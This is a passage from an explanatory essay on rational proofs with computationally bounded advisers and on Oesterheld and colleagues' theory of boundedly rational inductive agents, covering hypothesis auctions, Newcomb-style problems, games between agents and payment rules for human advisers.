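This doesn't affect Azar and Micali's theorem, because their adviser computes for free and any loss deters him. But it matters a great deal if computing costs him anything. Suppose he has tested every assignment but one. If he guesses the result of the last test, he is wrong half the time, and his average loss is half of 2⁻⁴⁰ times the largest payment. Running the test is worthwhile only if the largest payment is more than about two trillion times the cost of a test.

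In practice he would stop far earlier. He can test a random sample of assignments and report the fraction that work, just as the adviser in the coin model tosses a coin. If each test costs a millionth of the largest payment and about half the assignments work, he does best to stop after about 500 tests. His errors then lose him about 0.0005 of the largest payment, while testing every assignment would cost him more than that whole payment. The principal therefore gets a good estimate instead of the exact count she wanted.

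An estimate can be useless for some questions. If she wants to know whether any assignment makes the formula true, the answer may depend on a single assignment, and a sample of 500 will almost certainly miss it. Testing more assignments herself and averaging the scores makes the payment steadier but leaves the expected penalty the same, so it doesn't solve the problem.

A rule tailored to her question helps somewhat. If she only wants to know whether more than half the assignments work, she can use a V-shaped rule with its corner between the two counts on either side of that threshold. The smallest penalty for a wrong answer is then about a millionth of the largest payment. That is a million times larger than under the quadratic rule, but it still halves with each extra variable.

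Later work makes the size of the penalty part of the definition. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023) uses a lower bound, which the principal can compute, on the difference in expected reward between the adviser's best message and his second best. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) studies procedures in which a wrong answer always costs a substantial part of the payment, including some with several advisers who can't talk to each other. The adviser's utility gap is u if a wrong answer costs him at least 1/u of the payment. With the same payment rule, the gap is 2⁴⁰ for the exact count with 20 variables, but only a million for counting the 1s among 1,000 input bits.

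### Advisers with limited computing power

Guo, Hubácek and colleagues (2014), in *Rational arguments*, assume that the adviser's computing power is limited. The procedure must therefore ensure that he can do the work an honest answer requires and that a wrong answer reduces his pay by a noticeable amount. Neither condition is needed when the adviser has unlimited computing power.

Limits on the adviser's computing power also let the principal use cryptography. An adviser with unlimited computing power could break any code that relies on a hard computation, but a limited one has only a tiny probability of doing so. She can therefore encrypt her random questions so that he can't adapt his answers to them. The penalty for a false answer must exceed anything he could gain from the tiny chance of breaking the code, which is another reason to avoid penalties as small as 2⁻⁴⁰.

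Guo and colleagues give a procedure with one question and one reply, in which the principal's work grows more slowly than the input, so she doesn't have to read all of it. The procedure covers computations that divide into many short chains of steps, where doubling the input makes the longest chain only slightly longer. *Rational Sumchecks* (2015), by the same four researchers, extends the result to every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, try to bring such procedures closer to real applications.

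These schemes suit a client who rents computing time better than one who wants the answer to a hard counting problem. An adviser can finish a polynomial-time computation, so the client can set a payment that covers its cost. The penalty for a wrong answer must also be larger than what the adviser would save by skipping the work.

The principal may also have a reason to cheat. If the adviser honestly reports 3/8 for the small formula, she owes him 0.61 when her test assignment works and 0.86 when it doesn't. She can save 0.25 by choosing one that works and claiming that she picked it at random. If he expects this, an honest report may no longer be his best one. Inasawa and Yasunaga (2017), in *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers*, construct a three-message scheme for a principal who may cheat in this way.

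## What can be required of a decision-maker with limited computation

Halpern, Pass and Seeman's model leaves out the work of finding the best program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Herbert Simon's 1955 call for a standard of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity that people and animals actually have. Stuart Russell and his colleagues later proposed judging a machine by whether it runs the best program from a limited set, which leaves the machine's designer to find that program.

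In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead ask what an agent with limited computation should learn over a long series of decisions. They start with two problems for which the usual theory provides no usable guidance.

### A digit of π and an offer that depends on the answer

Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.6 or a bet that pays the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory assumes that the agent knows every relevant mathematical fact, so by its standard, the agent should work out the digit and take the bet if it is 1. The agent almost certainly can't do that calculation. Most people would take the 0.6, because they can't predict the digit any better than a coin toss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the general problem as "logical uncertainty", or how to assign something like probabilities to statements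 that one has neither proved nor disproved.

In the second problem, the agent chooses between a sure 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the sure 1/2 when faced with this choice, and 0 otherwise. A perfect reasoner knows what it will choose, and this leads to a contradiction in both cases. If it knows it will take the sure 1/2, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that one. If it knows it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the sure 1/2.

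In a simplified version of an offer from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), a buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expects him not to buy. Whatever he believes about her prediction, he must think at least one box has a chance of 1/2 or more of holding $3, so that box seems worth at least $1.50. But if her predictions are always right, he pays $1 for an empty box every time he buys. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) notes that he will regret any of his three choices as soon as he makes it, and raises the question of whether anyone could really make such an offer.

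Oesterheld and colleagues agree that their version is unrealistic. They chose it because the same thing happens in games between rational players, where each player tries to predict the other and may gain by proving the other's prediction wrong.

The contradiction disappears if the reasoner may answer at random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that queries an oracle about whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be false, so the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability. But Filan (2023), in an interview with Oesterheld, points out that nothing that exists could implement such an oracle.

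### The setting

In each round t, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The options may change from round to round and may depend on the agent's earlier choices. The agent tries to maximise the reward in the current round only.

The theory assigns no reward to an option the agent didn't take. A principal who books one headliner never learns what another would have earned, and the theory doesn't assume that this amount exists. This removes the contradiction in the self-referring offer, because the second option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, and its value in other rounds doesn't matter.

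Rewards must also arrive by a fixed date. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) observes that examples like Oesterheld's only involve mathematical questions whose answers are known by the payout date. A bet that the digit 7 appears infinitely often in π would have no such date.

Oesterheld and colleagues require only that an agent do well in the long run. They don't try to specify how it should spend ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds it should bet on a famous conjecture, and they think no theory could.

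In each round the agent chooses an option and states an estimate e_t of its reward. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. (An adviser paid by a decision scoring rule similarly reports a recommendation and its expected utility.) The designer chooses the class of hypotheses that the agent must consider, such as all programs that run within a certain time or fit into 8 megabytes.

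### Two requirements

The first requirement is that the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards on average. After T rounds, its average overestimate is

(1/T) × the sum of (e_t − r_t) from t = 1 to T.

For any positive ε, this must eventually stay below ε. An agent that always estimates 0.7 and earns 0.6 fails this requirement. The requirement alone doesn't improve the agent's choices, because an agent can meet it by always taking the worst option and estimating 0.

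The second requirement, coverage, makes it hard for the agent to keep its estimates low. It uses three terms:

- A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. In that round, the agent rejects the hypothesis.
- A test set for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended.
- The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over the test rounds so far.

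The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds, or if the record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) is an agent that doesn't overestimate on average and covers every hypothesis in its class. The next section gives an algorithm that meets both requirements with only slightly more computation than the hypotheses use.

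Suppose a hypothesis promises a reward of 0.8 in each of three tests, and the actual rewards are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Its record is −0.3 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.8, and the agent may reject it for now. But if the rewards in later tests match what the hypothesis promises, its record stays at −0.8, and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it. To reject a hypothesis forever, the agent has to keep testing it and keep finding that the rewards fall short.

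The agent doesn't have to test a hypothesis that never outpromises it. A hypothesis can therefore specialise in one kind of decision and have no effect in all other rounds by promising 0 in them.

A test set may leave out some of the rounds in which the agent followed the recommendation. The agent must therefore decide which rounds count as tests before it sees the rewards. Otherwise, it could count only the ones with bad rewards. The formal definition doesn't include this condition, but Oesterheld and colleagues treat the list of tests as something the agent computes as it goes along, and their results for random payoffs rely on this.

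### Why hypotheses make promises

A simpler rule is to try several policies and follow the one that has earned the most. This can go wrong if the agent tests the policies on different problems. Suppose the options are sure payments of 0.3 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. Policy A always takes the largest payment. Policy B takes the smallest payment above 1/2, or the largest payment if none is.

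If the agent tests A in odd rounds and B in even rounds, A earns 0.4 on average in its tests and B earns 0.6. The agent then follows B, which earns 0.5 on average over all rounds, although A would earn 0.65.

Promises solve this problem because they can vary with the options. A hypothesis that recommends A's choices can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones, and both promises hold whenever the agent tests the hypothesis. The agent must therefore estimate at least 0.9 in nearly every even round. Because it is not allowed to overestimate, it must also earn that much.

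Testing policies in random rounds would also remove the bias, as random assignment does in a medical trial. But this works only if the environment can't predict the random choices, and Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that doesn't need that assumption. They argue that without randomness, every testing schedule gives misleading results for some sequence of problems.

### Applying the requirements to π

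Suppose that in round t the agent can take a sure payment x_t or bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. Let x_t be 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds. Assume the agent can't predict these digits better than chance.

| Hypothesis | Average change in its record per test | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Take x_t, promise x_t | 0 | Estimate at least x_t in all but finitely many rounds |
| Bet on π, promise 0.49 | +0.01 | Estimate at least 0.49 in all but finitely many rounds |
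| Bet on π, promise 0.9 | −0.4 | Keep testing it, but it may reject it |

Following the first hypothesis always earns exactly the reward it promises, so its record is 0 on any test set, and the agent can't keep rejecting it. An agent that covered only this hypothesis could take the sure payment every time and earn 0.5 on average.

The second hypothesis promises slightly less than the bet is worth on average. Its record therefore grows without limit if the agent keeps testing it, and the agent can't go on rejecting it either. The same is true of a promise of 0.499, or of 1/2 − ε for any positive ε. If the agent covers all these hypotheses, its estimates must come arbitrarily close to 1/2 or exceed it. (A promise of exactly 1/2 would be less useful. Its record would wander up and down, and the agent could reject it whenever the record reached a new low.)

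The agent's estimate must therefore be at least max(1/2, x_t), apart from an error that shrinks to zero. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its long-run average reward must reach the average of these amounts, (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6. It can earn that much only if it bets on π in nearly all odd rounds and takes the sure payment in nearly all even ones.

The third hypothesis always promises more than an agent with sensible estimates expects, so the agent has to test it infinitely often. The tests can become increasingly rare, however. If the agent tests the hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it runs 20 tests in the first million rounds. Together, these tests reduce the agent's expected total of 600,000 by about 4 and lower the record to about −8.

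The same reasoning applies to the self-referring offer. The sure option always pays the 1/2 promised by the hypothesis "take the sure option, promise 1/2", so the agent must estimate at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds and earn at least 1/2 on average. Since the other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take the sure option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Another hypothesis may recommend the other option and promise 1, in which case the agent must occasionally test that hypothesis, and each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 1.

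### A floor under the agent's rewards

The argument about the sure option generalizes. Suppose every round offers an option that pays at least L_t whenever the agent takes it, and some hypothesis in the class can identify both the option and the amount. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward is then at least the average of L_t, minus a shortfall that shrinks to zero. The hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L_t can never have a negative record, so the agent rejects it only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimates are at least L_t, and its average reward has to match its estimates in the long run.

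The guarantee applies only if some program in the hypothesis class can identify the option. Suppose an option pays 1 when some assignment of values makes a given formula with thousands of variables true. If no program in the class can determine which formulas have such an assignment, the agent may miss many safe payments of 1.

The floor protects an agent from people who try to extract money from it. In the example of the seller with two boxes, a loss of $1 counts as a reward of 0, no change as 1/3, and a gain of $2 as 1. Declining always gives a reward of 1/3, while buying from a seller who predicts perfectly gives 0. The agent must therefore learn to decline in nearly every round, though it may lose money for a while first.

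The same theorem implies that the agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. In a version with rewards between 0 and 1, one box always holds 0.1. The other holds 0.9 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is always right, an agent that takes only the second box gets 0.9, and an agent that takes both gets 0.1. The theorem therefore requires an average reward of at least 0.9.

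Causal decision theorists object that the boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses, so taking both would always have earned 0.1 more. They can't state this objection within the theory, because it doesn't specify what an untaken option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends, judging an act by the results one would expect on learning that one had chosen it. Someone who finds the causal argument convincing will therefore see the lack of rewards for untaken options as a flaw in the theory.

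### Random and unpredictable payoffs

Suppose every round includes a lottery, an option with a random payoff independent of the other rounds, and a hypothesis can identify the lottery and calculate its mean μ_t. With probability 1, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least the average of μ_t. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the lottery and promises μ_t − ε. By the law of large numbers, its record rises by about ε per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. If every option is a lottery with an easily computed mean, the agent learns to take the one with the highest mean.

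The digits of π aren't random, so the theory also needs a definition of payoffs that look random to an agent with limited computation. Oesterheld and colleagues adapt one from von Mises, Wald and Church. A sequence of payoffs is random with means μ_t if the average difference between payoff and mean tends to zero over every infinite set of rounds that someone with limited computing time can select in advance. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 isn't random with means of 1/2, because anyone can select the rounds that pay 1.

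For payoffs that pass this test, the agent again earns at least the average of μ_t in the long run. The agent's set of test rounds is one of these selections, so the rewards in those rounds average out to μ_t. The test for randomness must allow as much computing time as the agent uses. If it allowed only as much as one hypothesis uses, the agent's choice of test rounds might happen to follow a pattern in the digits.

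Under a second definition, due to Schnorr, a sequence is random if no gambler with limited computing time can grow her money without limit by betting on it at fair odds. Suppose an agent facing a binary option that is random in this sense kept falling well short of 1/2. It would have to keep rejecting a promise of, say, 0.4, so at infinitely many points 1 would have come up in less than 40% of the tests. A gambler could then stake 5% of her money on 0 at each test. At those points her money would have grown by at least about 0.9% per test on average, or more than 6,000-fold after 1,000 tests. This contradicts the assumption that the sequence is random.

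Nobody has proved that the digits of π are random in either sense. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. The conclusion about π therefore depends on an assumption that seems likely.

These results set a minimum, and the agent must earn more if a hypothesis finds a pattern. Suppose the sure payment is always 0.6, and one hypothesis computes the digit in every tenth round. It promises 1 when that digit is 1 and 0 in all other rounds. The agent must eventually follow it in nearly all the rounds where it promises 1, which raises the agent's average reward from 0.6 to about 0.62.

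### Two agents in a game

Now suppose two BRIAs play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other round after round. Each agent's reward depends on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

An agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If it defects every time, it gets at least 0.2, its maximin value. The reward floor therefore ensures that each agent earns at least 0.2 on average in the long run.

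Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, meaning a result that a wide range of outcomes is possible. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin values, there is a pair of BRIAs whose play comes arbitrarily close to it. One such pattern is mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 0.6.

An example of such a pair shows how the proof works. Both agents always estimate 0.3. In 98% of rounds, both cooperate and test nothing. In another 1%, the first agent tests every hypothesis that promises more than 0.3, while the second agent defects. In the last 1%, they swap roles. The agents learn which kind of round it is from a shared random signal that the hypotheses can't predict.

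A hypothesis that promises more than 0.3 can earn at most 0.2 when tested, because the other agent is defecting, so its record falls by more than 0.1 with each test. The agents therefore have grounds to reject every such hypothesis. They earn about 0.59 on average, so they don't overestimate either. They meet both requirements while cooperating nearly all the time.

These agents can cooperate even though they care only about the current round, because neither requirement involves comparing their reward with what they would have earned by defecting in that round. In the folk theorems for repeated games, by contrast, players cooperate because they fear that defecting will lower their later payoffs.

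But the construction also shows how weak the requirements are. The promise in the hypothesis "cooperate, promise 0.58" would hold in 98% of rounds, but the agent tests this hypothesis only when the other agent is defecting, and cooperating then earns 0. The requirements therefore allow the agent to reject an accurate hypothesis forever and to keep an estimate about half as large as its actual reward.

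The theorem allows many other patterns too:

| Pattern of play | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both cooperate in half the rounds; only the second cooperates in the rest | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Both cooperate in a tenth of the rounds; both defect in the rest | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The BRIA criterion can even allow one-sided results in a competitive game. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins show the same side, and the other wins 1 if they don't. Neither heads nor tails guarantees a win, so the guaranteed payoff is 0, and one agent in a suitably built pair of BRIAs could win 90% of the rounds forever.

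*infra bayesian haggling* makes a similar complaint about Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In repeated games, folk theorems leave it very unclear whether such equilibria will be efficient. The paper sketches another kind of equilibrium that would typically be efficient between two players, but the argument is informal and doesn't yet lead to a precise conjecture.

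Sometimes the requirements do force agents to cooperate. If two agents are exact copies and see the same things, they always make the same choice. Cooperating then gives a reward of 0.6 every time and defecting gives 0.2, so the reward floor rises to 0.6 and both must cooperate in nearly every round.

Small differences between the agents can undo this. Oesterheld told Filan that a hypothesis might base its recommendation to cooperate or defect on a pixel on the wall. If each agent sees a different wall, one can defect while the other cooperates. Suppose the other agent cooperates in 90% of the rounds in which the hypothesis recommends defecting. Defecting in those rounds then earns 0.92 on average and cooperating earns 0.54, so if the hypothesis promises 0.9 for defecting, the agent earns at least that on average. Once both agents follow hypotheses like this, cooperation breaks down.

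Oesterheld said that the agents in his experiments generally learned to defect, although their hypotheses were fairly simple and didn't try to coordinate. Other versions of the paper prove that, under certain assumptions, the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, which in this game is mutual defection. He was still unsure whether agents would cooperate if they weren't exact copies and nobody had tuned them to cooperate.

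### How long the long run is

All these guarantees concern the average over infinitely many rounds. An agent could take the worst option for a billion rounds, then start behaving well, and still qualify as a BRIA. A principal therefore can't tell from any finite history whether an agent meets the requirements, and the requirements don't constrain an adviser she hires for a single decision.

How quickly a particular agent learns depends on how it schedules its tests. Oesterheld says in the interview with Filan that it also matters how soon the agent starts testing the right hypothesis, whether that hypothesis is unlucky at first, and how much time the agent spends on bad hypotheses. Testing everything early helps the agent find a good hypothesis sooner, but it also wastes more rounds on bad ones, even after the agent has found the good one.

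The agent never stops testing, which is dangerous if some options can do great harm. If a hypothesis keeps recommending a ruinous option and predicting a reward of 1, the agent has to keep taking that option, though less and less often. These tests hardly change the average reward as long as the agent can recover after each one. If an option could bankrupt the principal's company, the principal would have to remove it from the list before the agent chooses.

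### Decisions with later consequences

An agent that considers only the current round can do badly over time. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.6 and option B gives 0.7, but after the agent takes B, both options give only 0.1 for the next ten rounds. The hypothesis "take B" can correctly predict a reward of 0.7 in normal rounds and 0.1 in bad ones, so the agent must take B in nearly every normal round. It then averages about 0.15 per round, when it could have had 0.6 by always taking A.

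If the problem restarts every eleven rounds, the designer can treat each block of eleven as one decision and have the agent choose a plan for the whole block. If it never restarts, hypotheses could instead promise the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Oesterheld told Filan that this would probably work, but he hadn't analysed it in detail.

The agent may interrupt a good plan to test another hypothesis. If it does so in 1% of rounds, independently each time, a 100-step plan has about a 37% chance of finishing undisturbed. A hypothesis with such a plan has to promise a lower reward to allow for the interruptions, so the agent may choose a worse but shorter plan.

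## Building a bounded decision-maker by auctioning each choice

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets both requirements. In every round, the hypotheses bid for the right to make the agent's choice. Each hypothesis has a wealth, which works like an account balance, and a round has four steps:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is smaller.
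2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and states the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis, including the winner, receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n.

Without the limit on bids, a hypothesis that always promised 1 would win every round, however bad its recommendations were. The allowance lets a hypothesis that has lost its wealth bid again later.

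### Two hypotheses in an auction

Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends an option that always pays 0.6, and promises 0.6. Hypothesis 2 recommends an option that always pays 0.5, but promises 0.9. Both start with a wealth of 1. (In the original algorithm they start with nothing.) When hypothesis 1 wins, it pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back, so it can always afford its bid. Hypothesis 2 does worse:

| Round | Wealth of hypothesis 2 | Its bid | Winner | Agent's estimate | Reward |
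|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 2 | 0.646 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.627 | 0.627 | 2 | 0.627 | 0.5 |

From round 2 on, hypothesis 2 can't afford to bid what it promises, so it bids everything it has. Each win leaves it with the 0.5 it just earned, and it must collect more than 0.1 in allowance before it can outbid hypothesis 1 again. Its allowance in round n is 1/(4n), so this takes longer each time. It next wins in rounds 12, 18, 27, 41, 61 and 91, and after that the round number of each win is about 1.5 times that of the one before. In a million rounds the agent tests it 34 times and so earns 3.4 less than the possible 600,000.

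The agent also becomes slower to notice a change. If the option recommended by hypothesis 2 began to pay 0.9 in round 62, the agent would find out in round 91. Hypothesis 2 would then earn 0.9 for a bid of just over 0.6, and would have enough money to bid its full promise from the next round on. If the change came soon after round one million, the agent wouldn't notice it for about 350,000 rounds.

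### Why the auction meets both requirements

The first requirement is that the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards on average. In each round, the winner loses the amount by which the agent overestimated, since the estimate is the winning bid. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, and rewards are never negative, so wealth never falls below zero. If the hypotheses start with nothing, they can only lose what they received as allowance or gained earlier, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. With an allowance of 1/(n·i²), all the hypotheses together receive about 1.64/n in round n, which adds up to about 24 over a million rounds. The average overestimate is then at most 0.000024, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue.

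The second requirement, coverage, allows the agent to keep rejecting a hypothesis only if tests show that it breaks its promises. The agent rejects a hypothesis when the winning bid is lower than what the hypothesis promises. Suppose this happens infinitely often. In each of those rounds, the hypothesis had too little wealth to bid its full promise. If it stopped winning for good, its allowance would eventually raise its wealth above 1, which is enough to bid any promise in full, and the agent could no longer reject it. So it must keep winning from time to time, and each win is a test because the agent takes the option it recommends.

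Its wealth is its total allowance plus its net gains from these tests. In the rounds where the agent rejects it, its wealth is below 1 even though its total allowance has grown without limit, so its losses must also have grown without limit. Its record, which compares rewards with promises, is at least as bad as these losses because it never bids more than it promises. The record therefore falls towards minus infinity, as coverage requires.

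The auction also avoids a problem with decision markets, where a trader could keep an option from being chosen by giving it a low price that nobody would then test. In the auction, a low promise loses, and the agent tries an option if even one hypothesis promises a high reward for it and has enough wealth to bid that much. If the hypothesis was wrong, it loses wealth. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a forum post about extending the method, credits auctions with solving the problem that nobody can observe the results of untaken actions.

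### Choosing the allowance

The designer can use any allowance that gives each hypothesis an unlimited total over time and whose average payout per round tends to zero.

With an allowance of 1/(n·i²), hypotheses late in the list may take a very long time to accumulate enough to win. If hypothesis 10 starts with nothing and has to outbid a rival that bids 0.6, its allowance alone will take about 6 × 10²⁵ rounds to add up to that amount. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets both conditions and reaches 0.6 in about 950 rounds. But in the example, the agent would test hypothesis 2 about 5,000 times in the first million rounds instead of 34, and lose about 500 in reward instead of 3.4. A designer who has some idea which hypotheses are plausible can put them early in the list.

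### What the agent costs to compute

The list of hypotheses may be infinite, so the agent can't run all of them in every round. A hypothesis with no wealth can't bid, so the agent doesn't need to run it. The designer can withhold the allowance from hypothesis i until, say, round 10ⁱ. The agent then runs only six hypotheses in round one million and nine in round one billion.

Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove their first theorem about running time. Suppose a program can list the hypotheses, and each one needs at most a constant times g(t) steps in round t, where the constant can differ between hypotheses. An agent can then cover all of them in about g(t)·q(t) steps, where q grows without limit but as slowly as the designer likes, provided it is quick to compute. The factor q is needed because the number of active hypotheses keeps growing and later hypotheses may have larger constants.

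Their second theorem shows that the agent needs this extra running time if it covers every hypothesis that runs within a constant times g(t) steps. Suppose the agent also ran within that limit. One of the hypotheses could then run a copy of the agent to compute its choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. Whenever the agent's own estimate was below 1, it would reject this hypothesis without testing it, because it would never take the recommended option. In rounds with only one option, or where the agent estimated 1, the hypothesis would promise 0, so tests in those rounds couldn't make its record worse. The agent would therefore fail to cover this hypothesis.

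The theorem assumes that the agent infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1. No hypothesis in the auction can do this to the agent, because running the whole auction takes more time than any single hypothesis is allowed. The same argument without a time limit shows that no computable agent of this kind can cover every computable hypothesis.

### The auction as a payout rule

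A principal could also hire people in this way. In a decision auction, the highest bidder makes the choice, pays a price and receives the resulting reward. If the price p is the highest rival bid, as in a second-price auction, the winning adviser holds one share in the principal's result y and earns y − p, while the losers earn nothing. The principal keeps p, and the winner bears all the risk.

For a fixed p, this payment is a decision scoring rule. (The calculation here isn't taken from Oesterheld and colleagues or from Oesterheld and Conitzer.) Those rules have the form

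f(m)·(y − m) + F(m),

where m is the reported mean and f, the number of shares, is never negative and never falls. In the auction, m is the bid. Below p, both f(m) and F(m) are 0. Above p, f(m) is 1 and F(m) is m − p, so the payment is (y − m) + (m − p) = y − p. The slope f jumps from 0 to 1 at p, which is allowed.

If p is 0.5, an adviser whose best act has a mean of 0.6 expects to earn 0.1 by bidding honestly, while one whose best act has a mean of 0.4 would lose 0.1 on average if he bid enough to win. The principal learns only whether the winner's mean is above p, just as she would by selling a single share at a fixed price.

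The result is more interesting if the adviser doesn't know p. Suppose he thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever he knows about the acts. For a bid of m, his average payment is then the integral of y − p from 0 to m, which is

my − m²/2.

This is the simple decision scoring rule from the earlier section on recommendations. More generally, f(m) is the chance that a bid of m wins, which can't fall as the bid rises. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* treats mechanism design and scoring rules within one theory, so we should expect the auction to have the same form.

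If the winner pays his own bid instead, honesty is no longer his best strategy, because an adviser who bids his true mean earns nothing on average even when he wins. If his best act has a mean of 0.6, and he again thinks the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a bid of b wins with probability b and earns him b(0.6 − b) on average. His best bid is 0.3, which earns him 0.09 on average. The principal sees a bid of 0.3 for an act with a mean of 0.6, and she may get a worse act if another adviser lowers his bid by less.

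Sano and Tsuruoka (2025) find a similar contrast in procurement auctions where suppliers compete on price and quality, and the buyer judges quality subjectively. In a first-score auction, uncertainty about the buyer's judgment makes suppliers bid cautiously. A second-score auction has an equilibrium in which they bid truthfully regardless of the uncertainty.

### Why programs can pay their own bids

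The algorithm for the bounded agent makes the winner pay its own bid because Oesterheld and colleagues wanted the simplest format. The theorem holds because it makes no assumption about the bidders' goals. Each hypothesis is a fixed program that includes its promises. If an option pays 0.6, a program that promises 0.6 for it outbids one that promises 0.3. The higher bidder never makes a profit but keeps winning, because wealth only limits how much a program can bid. The agent selects programs by their records, so they don't need to be designed to seek profit.

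This depends on having the right programs in the list. Suppose the only hypothesis that recommends the 0.6 option promises 0.3, while another promises 0.4 and recommends an option that pays 0.4. The agent will settle on the 0.4 option and still meet both requirements for that list. A list of all programs within a time limit usually avoids this problem, because changing a constant promise from 0.3 to 0.6 takes almost no extra computing time.

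A program that faces no competition can also build up wealth and then waste it. Suppose it promises 0.5 and earns 0.6 in each of 1,000 rounds, for a total profit of 100. It can then promise 1 and recommend an option that pays 0 for about 100 rounds before it runs out of wealth. The agent hasn't overestimated on average, because its earlier estimates were too low. A rival that promises 0.6 for the same option prevents this by winning the first 1,000 rounds.

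Oesterheld and colleagues say that a second-price auction would work just as well but requires more care with the agent's estimate. Suppose two hypotheses promise 0.6 and 0.5, and both keep their promises. The first wins every round and pays 0.5. If the agent states this price as its estimate, it rejects the first hypothesis forever, despite that hypothesis's perfect record. If the agent states the highest bid instead, it may overestimate forever. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and earns 0.6 makes a profit whenever it pays only 0.5, so it never runs out of wealth. Listing every hypothesis more than once rules out both failures, because the copy eventually has enough wealth to push the price up to the promise.

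### Auctions among human advisers

Human advisers usually want money, and a principal may need their advice on only one decision, so she can't use the theorem about programs to predict how an auction among them will turn out. A second-price auction gives advisers a reason to bid honestly only if learning the others' bids wouldn't change their own estimates, but it would when they are all estimating the value of the same act.

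The difficulty is the winner's curse. Singh (2025) explains it in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* by supposing that a group's average estimate is about right, so the winner's estimate, which is the highest, is probably too high. Suppose an act is worth 0.5, and each of five advisers independently makes an estimate equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. On average, the highest estimate is 0.567 and the second-highest is 0.533. If they all bid their estimates, the winner pays the second-highest bid, which averages 0.533, for something worth 0.5. With 20 advisers, the average price rises to 0.581.

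An experienced adviser will therefore bid less than his estimate, so the principal can't infer his forecast from the bid. If the advisers favour different acts, an act may also win because somebody badly overestimated it. Programs that overestimate lose wealth, and programs that allow for the winner's curse replace them, but this takes many rounds. For a single decision, the principal can use the procedure from the section on several advisers, in which each recommendation already takes account of what the others know.

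Limited wealth is another problem, because an adviser who knows of an act worth 0.6 but can pay only 0.2 loses to anyone who bids 0.5. If 1 stands for £100,000, he would need £50,000 to win. The principal can make the auction affordable by selling only 2% of the result, which reduces the price to £1,000.

But selling only a small share of the result also makes it cheap for an outsider to buy the decision. An honest adviser would bid £1,200 for 2% of an act worth £60,000. An outsider who would receive a private commission of £500 for an act worth only £40,000 can bid up to £1,300, which is the commission plus 2% of £40,000. He wins, and the principal's result falls by £20,000. If she sold the whole result, he would need a commission of more than £20,000 to outbid the adviser.

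She also can't copy the allowance directly, because a program can use its allowance only to bid, whereas people who receive regular payments may keep them.

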